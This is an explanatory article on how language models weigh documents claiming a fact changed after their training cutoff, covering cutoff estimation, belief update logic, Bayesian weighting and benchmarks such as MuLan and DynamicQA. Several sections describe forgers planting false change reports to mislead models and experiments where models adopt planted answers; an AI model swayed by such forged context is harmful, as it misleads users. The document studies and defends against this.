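# Claims that a fact has recently changed, and how they override what a language model knows

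## Training cutoffs and the facts a model stores

A large language model learns to write by training on an enormous body of text, from which it also picks up facts, such as who runs a company, what a drug treats, or where an athlete plays. Its developer stops gathering that text at some date, but the model stays in use for months or years afterward, while companies change chief executives and athletes change teams. Some documents correctly report such changes and so contradict what the model learned. Others report changes that never happened. The model has trouble telling the two apart because its training text was gathered before either was written.

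Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, illustrate this with the baseball player Juan Soto. The model's training data ends with 2024, and the model has stored the San Diego Padres as Soto's team. A user asks which team he plays for and supplies a paragraph from 2025 reporting that he has joined the New York Mets. The model should answer "the Mets", because players often change teams and its training data ends before 2025.

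If a paragraph about Soto's team in 2025 names the Chicago White Sox instead of the Mets, it is false, but a model that has stored his team as the Padres has just as much reason to accept it. Both versions contradict the stored fact, players change teams, and 2025 is after the model's training cutoff. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot reject the White Sox version on these grounds and has to find other cues. A paragraph that gives Soto's birthplace as Havana is easier to reject, because the model has stored Santo Domingo and birthplaces don't change.

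The invented paragraphs in their dataset are also convincing. For each question, a language model picked a plausible wrong answer similar to the real one (for a player, another team in the same league), received the date of the real change, and wrote three or four sentences of ordinary prose around the wrong answer, so neither the date nor the style reveals the fabrication.

### Memory, context and conflict

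The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. *Stored knowledge* is what the model can answer using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Research papers usually call this parametric knowledge or parametric memory. Experimenters measure it by asking questions *closed-book*, with no document attached. The *context* is the text the model receives when it is used, including the user's question, any attached documents and any search results.

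Developers get past the cutoff mostly through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software fetches relevant documents from the web or a private collection and puts them in the context before the model answers. This lets a chatbot discuss this morning's news, but it also makes the answer depend on text from other people, who may have written it only yesterday and may have a motive for what they say.

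A *knowledge conflict* arises when the context disagrees with stored knowledge, or when documents in the context disagree with each other. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) lists updated information as a prevalent cause of the first kind. A *change claim* is a statement that a fact the model remembers used to be true but has since changed. It reports a *genuine update* if it is true, as in the Mets paragraph, and a *fabricated update* if someone invented it, as in the White Sox paragraph. Facts that can change over time, such as a player's team, are *mutable*, and those that cannot, such as a birthplace, are *stable*.

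### Where the cutoff falls

Developers publish cutoffs for most models, and the dates vary. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on new biomedical studies, lists June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and September 2025 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. By October 2026, these cutoffs were roughly three months to a year old.

A single cutoff date makes the limit of a model's knowledge look sharper than it is. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives each model a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive. These are July 2025 and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both are January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. Gaps between the two dates probably arise because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data covers the last months before any cutoff thinly.

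Old training material can also make a model's knowledge more dated than its stated cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated an "effective cutoff" separately for each resource, such as an encyclopedia, by testing models on many dated versions of it and finding the version they predicted best. For many models, that version was much older than the reported cutoff. The paper attributes this to faulty removal of duplicate pages and to web crawls that contain pages far older than the crawl. For example, a layperson might ask for tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but learned the tax code from 2022. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also know things from up to a few months after its stated cutoff, and that only its release date is a firm upper bound.

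*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Lodz, tests directly where a model's knowledge ends by questioning it about the news. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept the 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They excluded questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo. Each model answered all the questions closed-book and was allowed to write "I don't know". A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the reference. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

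They then sorted the scores by event date and ran a changepoint algorithm called PELT on them. PELT divides the sequence into segments and chooses the cuts that keep the scores closest to their segment's average. It adds a fixed penalty for each extra cut so that it does not cut at every small fluctuation. A cut after which the average drops is a candidate cutoff. The method does not assume that a model has exactly one cutoff.

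Some models do appear to have a single cutoff. The scores of xAI's Grok-4 stay near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fall sharply within a few weeks, while its refusals rise from 6.5% to 77.0%. This fits the company's declared cutoff of November 2024. For Claude Sonnet 4, however, the PELT algorithm finds two breaks, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score is 1.25 before the first, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second. The second break fits the model's declared cutoff of January 2025. To explain the first, Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training run may have ended in early 2023, with only selective additions afterwards.

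A careful reader might not rely on that last reading, because eleven of the benchmark's models, from nine different developers, have their first break in the same two weeks of late February 2023.

 

Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a phase of training at the same time, so the break their models share at March 2023 may have another cause. The questions may get harder from that month onwards, or the developers may all have used the same body of web text. The evidence for several partial cutoffs is stronger where the breaks fall at different dates in different models, as most of the later breaks do.

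A model's own statement of its cutoff can also be wrong. Grok-4 gives a date in late 2023, about a year too early. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gives September 2021, but its scores drop in September 2023, and OpenAI declares an even later cutoff. After the drop, it declines only 32.2% of questions, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model that is wrong about its cutoff cannot easily determine whether a reported change happened after it.

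Still, the training cutoff has a measurable effect. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) scored models on forecasting questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. Human forecasters found the questions on either side about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243.

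A model's training cutoff does not show which particular facts the model stores. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked five models closed-book about 1,825 events from January 2020 to April 2024, all earlier than the models' reported cutoffs. GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 749. On events after the cutoff, accuracy fell to between 1.3% and 10.0%. Wallat and colleagues also found some correct answers about facts that changed in 2025. GPT-OSS-120B got 11.5% of them right without any document, which they attributed to lucky guesses and to changes that the press had announced in advance.

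Learning a new version of a fact does not always erase the old one from a model's weights. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes an experiment with made-up facts, in which the researchers rewrote every training sentence about a fact partway through training so that it gave a new answer. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but when they had to check a proposed answer, they accepted either the old one or the new one. A model trained on text from before and after a real change may well store both versions.

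### Three ways to contradict a memory

Suppose again that a model has learned that Soto plays for the Padres. A document might claim that he never played for them. This is a correction, because it implies that what the model learned was wrong. The training data presumably contained many separate reports of him playing for the Padres, and all of them would have to be mistaken for the correction to be true.

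A claim that a fact has changed doesn't contradict earlier reports of that fact. "Soto plays for the Padres" can be true in one year and "Soto plays for the Mets" in a later one, so a model can be entirely confident in its memory without that memory contradicting the claim. This also helps a forger, who has to overcome the model's memory to convince it that Soto never played for the Padres, but not to convince it that he has left them.

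The remaining kind of claim is that experts have changed their minds. The underlying facts may be the same even though experts now assess the evidence differently, as with the question of whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. A model can partly evaluate such a claim because it has learned about the older studies and can consider what evidence would overturn them, but it doesn't know about studies published after its training cutoff.

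*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) similarly sorts disagreements between search results, separating outdated information, misinformation, and conflicting opinions or research outcomes. It sets a different expected behaviour for each, and for outdated information a system should go with the most recent source. In its collection of 458 search queries, annotators attributed 62 conflicts to outdated information and only 5 to misinformation, according to the counts in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026). This ratio is a poor guide to whether a system should believe change claims by default where some may be forged, because the queries came partly from question sets built around facts that change, and nobody was trying to deceive the system.

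Sorting conflicts also requires being able to tell which kind each one is. Two undated sentences that name different teams could reflect a change or a mistake. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had to add an explicit date to each statement in one large group of their test cases to make the order of events unambiguous.

A model can use its stored knowledge to catch some fabricated updates, such as a claim that a company's new chief executive is someone who died before the training cutoff. It may also have some sense of whether and how often a fact changes. But the model can't use this knowledge to determine whether a player who changed teams after the cutoff joined the Mets or the White Sox.

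### False acceptance and false rejection

A model that believes a fabricated update commits a *false acceptance*, and one that disbelieves a genuine update commits a *false rejection*.

Lai and Huang gave models short news-style passages that supported a planted wrong answer, and told them that the passage might be incorrect and that they should give the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer for 42.7% of events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of events after it. The later cases were new events rather than changed facts, so the model had no old value to compare with the passage. When a claim says a fact has changed, the model does have an old value, but the claim gives it a reason to think that value is out of date.

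Models sometimes falsely reject a change even when the evidence for it is in the prompt. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on athletes who had changed clubs after the training cutoff, and included each player's current Wikipedia page in the prompt. The small open model qwen3-8b still endorsed the old club in 8 of 49 cases, while the larger gemma-4-31b did so in none of 50.

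Suppose a model that relies on its memory alone accepts a share *a* of all plausible change claims. It can't tell genuine updates from fabricated ones, so its rate of false acceptance is *a* and its rate of false rejection is 1 − *a*. The two rates always add up to one, so making the model accept more or fewer claims lowers one rate only by raising the other. To reduce both at once, the model needs information that differs between true and invented claims, such as the source's record, a second document, or how likely that particular change was beforehand.

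## When a recent report should outweigh stored knowledge

When a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, that knowledge may have been wrong all along, or the world may have changed since the training cutoff. The same ambiguity arises when a new database entry disagrees with an old one. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991), in *On the Difference between Updating a Knowledge Base and Revising It*, argued that the two cases need different rules of reasoning.

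### Revision and update

Katsuno and Mendelzon call a change of belief a *revision* when someone learns more about a world that has stayed the same, and an *update* when the world itself has changed. The 1992 reprint of their paper gives the example of a database instruction to raise an employee's salary by 5%, which is an update, since the old figure was correct before the raise.

In one standard example, an observer looks through a doorway into a dim room and can see that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both, and can't tell which. The observer then learns that the book is on the table. Whether the observer can conclude that the magazine is not on the table depends on how the book came to be there.

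If nothing in the room has moved and somebody has simply taken a closer look, the observer's change of belief is called revision. Before the news, either the book alone or the magazine alone could have been on the table. The news rules out the magazine alone, so the observer can conclude that the magazine is not on the table.

Now suppose that a robot has gone in with orders to put the book on the table unless it is already there. The observer has to consider each possibility separately. If only the book was there, the robot did nothing and the magazine is still somewhere else. If only the magazine was there, the robot put the book beside it. The observer therefore knows that the book is on the table but can't tell whether the magazine is. This kind of reasoning is called update. Revision would instead conclude that the magazine is not on the table, which means that if it was there before,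 it must have left by itself.

Aravanis (2021), in *Relevance in Belief Update*, works through the reverse case, in which the robot puts the book on the floor and revision wrongly produces the belief that the magazine is on the table. Aravanis also proves that some procedures make the same mistake even though they satisfy all of Katsuno and Mendelzon's formal conditions for update. The paper therefore adds a condition that news about one thing must leave unrelated things as they were. Under this condition, a model that reads about Soto's move to the Mets should update his current team and related facts, such as his home stadium, but not his birthplace.

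Much of the difference between revision and update comes from leaving dates out of sentences. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, point out that "the block is on the table" implicitly refers to the present, whereas "at time 0 the block is on the table" can never stop being true. They show that when every statement has a time attached, update satisfies all the standard conditions for revision except a technical one, which requires the agent to be able to rank every possible history by plausibility. In the same way, a model can keep the fact that Soto once played for the Padres and still accept that he now plays for the Mets.

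Logic of this kind can't settle whether to believe the paragraph about the Mets, because it doesn't determine which of the two operations applies. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a bird that is thought to have a broken wing until somebody sees it fly. Either the wing has healed or it was never broken, and the sighting fits both explanations. Update always assumes a recent change. If a database lists a table in Office 1 and a new entry puts it in Office 2, update treats the table as having been moved, even though the first entry may have been a typing error.

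The rules for belief revision and belief update both require an agent to believe a new statement once it arrives. Friedman and Halpern model this by assuming that an agent observes only things that are true. That is reasonable for someone who saw the change happen, but it is a poor assumption for a chatbot reading a web page. Dropping the assumption requires probabilities.

### The chance that a fact has changed

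Before any report arrives, a model can already estimate how likely its stored fact is to be out of date. If facts of some kind change at a steady average rate, the chance that one of them has stayed the same for a given time is exp(−rate × time), as with the decay of a radioactive atom. The chance that it has changed at least once is

*p* = 1 − exp(−rate × time),

where the time runs from the training cutoff to the present.

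Suppose, for illustration, that a baseball player changes teams 0.3 times a year on average and that the cutoff was 1.5 years ago. Rate × time is then 0.45 and *p* is 0.36. Before reading anything new, the model should put the probability that Soto has left the Padres at more than one in three.

A person's birthplace has a rate of change of zero. The model may still have stored the wrong city, so there is a tiny chance, for example 0.0001, that its answer needs replacing.

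How firmly the model remembers the Padres shouldn't affect how much weight it gives a recent report about them, because documents from before the cutoff contain no information about what happened afterward. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) also describes models giving outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones, so a model's confidence is a poor guide here.

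### Weighing the report

A report changes this estimate according to how much more often such reports appear when the change is real. Let *a* be the chance of seeing the report if the change happened, and *f* the chance of seeing it if the change didn't happen. (This *a* is a different quantity from the share of claims that a model accepts, for which the same letter stood earlier.) Bayes' rule, the standard rule for adjusting a probability to new evidence, then gives

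odds after the report = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*f*.

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so odds of 3 mean a probability of 0.75.

For the player, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56. Suppose that a search would find such a report for half of the players who have moved and for one in a hundred of those who haven't. Then *a*/*f* is 50, the odds rise to about 28, and the probability that he has moved is 0.97. For the birthplace, the same ratio raises the odds from 0.0001 to only 0.005, which is a probability of about 0.005. The model should accept the first report and reject the second, although both contradict its memory and come from equally good sources.

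This calculation depends heavily on the model having the right date. If a model assumes the present is its training cutoff, the elapsed time is zero, so *p* is zero and stays zero whatever the report. If it assumes a month has passed, *p* is about 0.025, and the report raises the probability only to 0.56 instead of 0.97. Overestimating the elapsed time makes a model accept reports too easily. GPT-OSS-120B, which gives its own cutoff as two years before its scores drop, would put the elapsed time in this example at 3.5 years and *p* at 0.65.

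The 0.97 is the probability that the player has moved. The report's claim is narrower, that he has moved to the Mets, so we must also allow for the chance that he moved to a different team. Major League Baseball has 30 teams, so he could have moved to any of 29. If all 29 are equally likely, and honest mistakes are spread evenly over them too, the probability that he is now with the Mets is 0.95. The drop from 0.97 is small because a mistaken report would have had to name the Mets out of 29 possible teams.

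A forger doesn't spread mistakes evenly. Suppose an adversary controls the document and would have written the same paragraph whether or not Soto had moved. The report is then equally likely either way, so *a*/*f* is 1 and the probability that he has moved stays at 0.36. The probability that he is with the team named in the paragraph also stays at about one in eighty. The Padres remain the model's best single answer, with a probability of 0.64, although the model should add that its information is 1.5 years old.

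A stored fact that is probably stale can still be likelier than any single alternative, so its staleness alone is not a reason to believe whatever replaces it. On the same assumptions, and if players never return to an old team, the chance that the player is still a Padre after ten years is only about 5%, but the chance that he is on any other particular team is only about 3%.

### How often answers change

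The rate of 0.3 is invented, and there are few good measurements to replace it. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) come closest in *How often do Answers Change?*. They sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer would be expected to change, from "within an hour" to "never". About three fifths of their initial questions came from three existing collections about time-sensitive facts. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the rest about events it had itself described.

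The same model assigned the classes. The researchers asked it about each question 13 times and kept its most frequent answer. Six graduate students then classified a sample of 240 questions, with three students judging each one. Their majority verdict matched the model's class in 76% of cases and was within one class of it in 81%. The classes are still one model's estimates, because nobody counted how often the answers had actually changed.

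The classes still help show how much the rate matters. The table assigns a round-number time to each of five classes and uses it in the two formulas, assuming a cutoff 1.5 years ago and a report for which *a*/*f* is 50. The classes come from Piryani and colleagues, but the times and the results calculated from them are illustrative.

| Expected time until the answer changes | Time assumed | Changes per year | Chance of a change since the cutoff | Chance after the report |
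|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a month | 1 month | 12 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Within a year | 1 year | 1 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Within a few years | 3 years | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| After many years | 20 years | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Not expected to change | none | 0 | 0.0001 (stored wrongly) | 0.005 |

A stored answer about something that changes monthly is useless after 1.5 years, even without a report of a change. For something that changes once in twenty years, the same report still leaves a one-in-five chance that nothing has changed, so it is sensible to want a second source.

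Assuming a steady rate of change is a simplification. Piryani and colleagues classed 1,121 of their questions as ones whose rate depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change several times a day during the Games but not between them, and a country's inflation rate needs checking more often in an economic crisis. Their count is probably too high, because they put a question in this group whenever the model's 13 answers differed, even if three other language models had judged its rate to be constant. Some of those differences may just reflect the model's own uncertainty. But rates do vary with circumstances, including for ball players, who mostly move when a contract ends or when the league allows trades. A player whose contract ran out a month after the cutoff is therefore much more likely to have left than the yearly average suggests. The formula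 can handle this if one adds up the rate period by period instead of multiplying one rate by the whole time.

Counting real handovers would be better than asking a model to guess, and the data exist. Elbadry and colleagues retrieved the full sequence of holders, with start and end dates, for 1,342 facts from Wikidata, a public database. The facts cover heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Dividing the number of handovers by the years observed would give a measured rate for each kind. These rates would overstate how often facts in general change, since the researchers picked these four kinds partly because their holders change often.

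The report also goes out of date. If the paragraph about the Mets is a year old, the chance that Soto has not moved since then is exp(−0.3), or 0.74, and the probability that he is still a Met falls from 0.95 to about 0.70. A model that has rightly replaced its memory with a document should discount the document for age at the same rate it used for its memory.

### More reports, or none

Further reports add strong evidence if they are independent, meaning that the error behind one wouldn't also produce the others. Each independent report multiplies the odds by its own *a*/*f*. A second report as good as the first raises the odds of a move from 28 to about 1,400, and the probability from 0.97 to 0.999.

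Copies of a report add almost no evidence. Suppose another website repeats whatever the first one publishes, so it would carry the story nine times in ten if the story were true and eight times in ten if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises the probability that the story is true from 0.966 to 0.970. The same applies to two newspapers that print the same agency story, or ten pages that summarise one post.

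Mistaking copies for independent reports does more damage when the original is weak. For example, an anonymous post with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move the probability that the player has changed teams from 0.36 to 0.53. If a search returns ten copies of the post and a model counts each as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 2 ten times and arrives at 0.998. Publishing the same text on ten pages takes little effort, so a model that counts pages is easy to fool.

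A search that finds no other reports is also evidence. If Soto had joined the Mets, hundreds of articles would mention it, and a search would come back empty perhaps one time in 20. If he hadn't, it would come back empty perhaps 19 times in 20, allowing for occasional rumours. These numbers, again illustrative, give a ratio of 0.05/0.95, or about 1/19, which cuts the odds from 28 to about 1.5 and the probability from 0.97 to about 0.60. So when the subject is a famous athlete, one good report that no other source repeats is not much more likely to be true than false.

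For an obscure subject, the same silence is much weaker evidence. The press might ignore a real change of coach at a small club 70% of the time. The ratio is then 0.70/0.95, and the 0.97 falls only to 0.95. Silence is also weak evidence against news that is an hour old, because other outlets haven't had time to write about it. A model therefore has to estimate how much coverage it would have found if the report were true before it treats a lack of coverage as evidence.

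The kind of coverage also matters. An article dated after the supposed move that describes Soto still batting for the Padres is much stronger evidence against the report than a search that finds nothing, because such an article would be unlikely to exist if he had left.

### Why forgers choose facts that change

Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood has good reason to present it as a change to a mutable fact, because a model that reasons correctly needs much less evidence to accept such a change. A report needs an *a*/*f* of about 33 to bring the model to 0.95 confidence in the player's move, but about 190,000 to bring it to the same confidence in a new birthplace, which no news article could reach. A model is therefore right to believe change claims about teams, prices and chief executives and to doubt them about birthplaces, but forgers can exploit this by making false claims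 about the first group.

If forgers respond to this, the ratio will differ between kinds of fact. The earlier figure of one false report per hundred players covered only honest mistakes. Suppose that forgers also plant a false report about one in ten of the players who haven't moved. Then *f* rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the ratio falls from 50 to about 4.5, and the probability after the report falls from 0.97 to 0.72. The ratio for birthplaces, which nobody forges, stays the same. A model that learned how far to trust reports about mutable facts in a setting without forgers would therefore be overconfident about the facts that forgers prefer.

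The number of forged reports varies by source and has to be measured. A company chatbot that reads only the company's own personnel records will encounter few, while one that reads product reviews or political news will encounter more. Some web pages contain false reports, but a model that demanded 190,000-to-1 evidence for every baseball trade would reject nearly every genuine update.

Evidence that a forger couldn't have produced helps show whether a report is genuine. A paragraph's date and prose style don't help, because the forger controls both, and neither do other pages the forger could have written. Getting a false name onto the Mets' own roster would mean breaking into the team's website, so the roster is much more likely to list Soto if he has joined the team than if he hasn't.

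### The cost of each error

Whether to act on a report with a probability of 0.97 also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a false acceptance is *k* times as bad as a false rejection, accepting the report is the better choice when its probability is above *k*/(*k* + 1). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and for a trivia question about baseball, even the 0.60 that remains after a search finds nothing is enough.

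An email might instead say that a supplier's bank account has changed. This is plausible because companies do change banks, which is why criminals send such emails. Paying a thief might be a hundred times as bad as paying the supplier a day late. In that case, the payment should go to the new account only if the claim is at least 99% likely to be true. If it is 97% likely, someone should first call the supplier on a number they had before the email arrived.

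With a product recall, by contrast, missing a real one is worse than passing on a false one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the maker has recalled a heart medicine since the cutoff, and a web page of middling quality, with a likelihood ratio of 10, reports that it has. The probability of a recall is then only about 0.09. But if missing a real recall is twenty times as bad as passing on a false one, the threshold for mentioning the report is about 0.05, so the model should mention it even though it is probably false.

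Checking the supplier's details by phone or looking at the maker's recall page can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold can't. A check is most useful when the probability is close to the threshold, because one more piece of evidence is then likely to change the decision. If no check is possible, the model can give both the stored answer and the reported one, with their dates, and let the user choose, since the user may have information about the supplier that the model lacks.

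## Whether models know which facts can change

A model can weigh a report about Soto's team differently from one about his birthplace only if it distinguishes facts that change from facts that don't. Researchers have looked for this distinction in models' statements about facts, their confidence in those facts, and their internal activations.

The simplest way to test whether a model knows which facts can change is to ask it. When Piryani and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B how soon various answers would change, it usually agreed with the student judges. But a model might classify questions correctly when asked and otherwise still treat changeable and fixed facts alike. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) therefore tests 12 models on 4,757 questions in seven languages, both by asking them whether an answer can change and by measuring how uncertain they are about the answer.

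Uncertainty is an ambiguous sign, though, because a model may also be unsure of a fact that can't change, such as where an obscure poet was born. A more direct method is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a sentence). If a very simple probe can separate mutable facts from stable ones, even for kinds of fact it never saw in training, then the activations contain information about mutability. This doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

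### Two benchmarks that disagreed

*MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) builds a benchmark from 35 kinds of fact in Wikidata. Twelve kinds have one fixed answer, such as a person's birthplace, and 13 have an answer that changes over time, such as a player's team. The other ten have several fixed answers, such as the countries that border France, and serve as a control. Training text names several neighbours for France and several clubs for the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, so a model that distinguished facts only by whether they have several answers would treat the two alike.

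The six models tested, all with 7 billion parameters, were less accurate and less confident on changing facts. Llama-2 gave its first token (a word or part of one) an average probability of 0.55 for facts with one fixed answer, 0.41 for those with several and 0.28 for changing facts. Much of that gap could exist because the models knew less about changing facts, but this is a weaker explanation for the probe results. Probes trained on some kinds of fact and tested on others correctly distinguished changing facts from facts with several fixed answers 74% to 88% of the time, while a classifier that saw only the wording of the question templates was right 60% of the time.

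Fierro and colleagues then tested whether changing facts are easier to overwrite. For each model, they took facts that it had answered correctly with high confidence and replaced each answer with a different one, picked at random from the same kind of fact. The prompt began with "Imagine that", stated the altered fact, and asked the model to complete a sentence about it. The *update success rate* is the share of completions that exactly matched the new answer. Llama-2 Chat's rate was 0.53 for changing facts and 0.40 for facts with one fixed answer. Most of the other models also had higher rates for changing facts, but the original LLaMA had a lower rate for changing facts (0.59) than for fixed ones (0.72).

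A model can go along with "Imagine that" without treating the statement as true. The rate therefore measures how easily a stated answer replaces a remembered one, which is only part of what happens when a model reads a news report.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *DYNAMICQA* (2024). They used Wikipedia passages instead of "Imagine that" prompts, and made false versions by replacing the answer with a similar name. Three 7-billion-parameter models answered each question without a passage, with the original passage and with the false one. The researchers classified facts by the number of edits to their Wikidata entries, calling a fact temporal if it had more than one edit and static if it had none.

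Their main metric, the *coherent persuasion score*, measures how far a passage shifts the model's answers. The model answers the question ten times without the passage and ten times with it. Software sorts each set of answers into groups with the same meaning, and computes an average probability distribution for each group. If there are *R* groups without the passage and *U* groups with it, the score is

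CP = 1/(*R* × *U*) × the sum of KL(*p_r*, *p_u*) over every pair of groups,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when they are identical. A high score means that the passage changed the answers a lot, but the score doesn't record the direction, so a passage that merely confused the model would also raise it. For this reason it helps that Marjanović and colleagues also counted *persuaded* cases, in which the model switched to the passage's answer, and *stubborn* ones, in which it repeated its own answer against the passage.

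Llama-2 Chat scored only slightly higher on static facts (6.87) than on temporal ones (6.59), but passages persuaded it in 78% of static cases and 61% of temporal ones. It was stubborn in 6% of static cases and 9% of temporal ones. Mistral and Qwen2 showed the same pattern. Of the predictors the researchers compared, the number of edits had the strongest relation to persuasion, although all of them together explained only about 14% of the variation.

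Marjanović and colleagues concluded that retrieval would struggle most with the facts that need updating most often. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper from the same line of work, still repeats the finding. If it is right, it would be easier to make a model accept a false birthplace than a false team, although the birthplace should require much more evidence. If MuLan is right, models at least tend to accept updates more readily for facts that can change.

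### Each study on the other's data

The two studies differed in their data, prompts and metrics, so it was unclear which difference mattered. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) repeated both studies and then swapped their setups. Each original result held up on its own data. The paper also fixed an error in DynamicQA's released code, which had checked answers given without a passage against both the correct name and the wrong name substituted for it. The correction raised Llama-2 Chat's closed-book accuracy on static facts from 0.13 to 0.23 but did not change the main finding.

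To swap the two datasets' formats, the researchers rewrote MuLan's sentence templates as questions and had Llama 3.3 70B write a Wikipedia-style passage for each fact. They also turned DynamicQA's questions into sentences to complete. Llama-2 Chat is the only model that both original studies used, and its results show the pattern most clearly.

| Measure for Llama-2 Chat | Data | Facts with one fixed answer, or static | Changing facts, or temporal |
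|---|---|---|---|
| Update success rate | MuLan | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Update success rate | DynamicQA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Coherent persuasion score | MuLan | 5.95 | 7.12 |
| Coherent persuasion score | DynamicQA | 6.86 | 6.61 |
| Cases persuaded | MuLan | 70% | 80% |
| Cases persuaded | DynamicQA | 73% | 58% |

Changing facts are easier to overwrite by every measure on MuLan's data and harder by every measure on DynamicQA's, so the choice of metric explains little of the disagreement. Results for other models mostly fit this pattern. Mistral and Qwen2 also had higher persuasion scores for changing facts on MuLan, and both Falcon models had lower update success for temporal facts on DynamicQA. The base version of Llama-2 was an exception on DynamicQA, with update success of 0.56 for temporal facts and 0.55 for static ones.

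Dey and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how DynamicQA identified facts that change. Of its 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 have an edit count of two, by their account only one more than the static facts. An edit doesn't always mean that the fact changed, since an editor may have corrected a mistake or replaced a name with a synonym. DynamicQA also uses the same kinds of question for temporal and static facts, including "Who was the director of [X]?", but a finished film's director doesn't change. MuLan sorts facts by kind, so the facts it labels as changing can change. That makes its data better suited to testing whether models know which facts can change, though it doesn't settle the question.

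Models also know some kinds of facts better than others. Llama-2 Chat answered 56% of MuLan's single-answer facts and 39% of its changing facts correctly without a passage, compared with 23% and 18% for DynamicQA's static and temporal facts. Most DynamicQA passages therefore did not contradict a correct memory. On MuLan, the gap suggests that models may give up changing facts more easily simply because they remember them less firmly. Choosing only confident answers for the "Imagine that" test reduces this problem, but one memory can still be weaker than another when both pass the confidence threshold.

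Many of DynamicQA's temporal facts may have several correct answers, since a film with three screenwriters may attract more edits than a film with one, but this would explain at most part of the difference between temporal and static facts. MuLan's control group gives the explanation some support. Passages persuaded Llama-2 Chat in only 56% of cases where a fact had several fixed answers, close to the 58% for DynamicQA's temporal facts. The update success rates don't fit the explanation, however. On MuLan, the rate was about the same for facts with several fixed answers (0.40) as for facts with one (0.39), while on DynamicQA it was much lower for temporal facts than for static ones.

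Dey and colleagues also ran both tests on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. On MuLan's update test, the 4-billion-parameter model overwrote changing facts more easily than single-answer facts, at 0.474 compared with 0.377. The paper describes the other two sizes as reversing the pattern, but the differences are tiny (0.687 compared with 0.694 for the 1-billion model, and 0.437 compared with 0.438 for the 12-billion one), so it is fairer to say that the advantage disappeared. On DynamicQA, passages persuaded all three sizes less often about temporal facts, and the gap was still 15 percentage points for the 12-billion model.

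The three studies leave open whether context reliably resolves conflicts over facts that change. None of them tested a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so they provide even less evidence about the much larger systems that people use in 2026. The evidence that activations contain information about whether a fact can change is stronger, because the dispute over overwriting doesn't undermine MuLan's probes.

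### Facts that have changed since the cutoff

Knowing that players change teams is different from knowing that Soto has changed teams. Elbadry and colleagues looked for signs of the second kind of knowledge in six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used their Wikidata histories of office-holders, coaches and owners to write 3,511 questions, each about one year between 2010 and 2026. A fact has *drifted* for a model if the right answer to the question is someone who took over after the model's training cutoff. The researchers compared each answer with the full list of past holders to assign it one of five knowledge states.

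| State | Drifted? | What the model answers | Example from Llama-2 7B Chat, cutoff September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Mark Carney at the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, when it was Sharp |
| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had already left before the cutoff | Thomas Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when it was Luis Enrique |
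| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when it was Josh Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026, when it was Jelavić |

A model that still puts Soto at the Padres is in the obsolete-current state. When a fact had drifted, Llama-2 gave this kind of outdated answer 355 times, naming a real former holder. It named someone who had never held the post 864 times. Users will often be wrong to assume that a model's answer was once true, at least with models this small.

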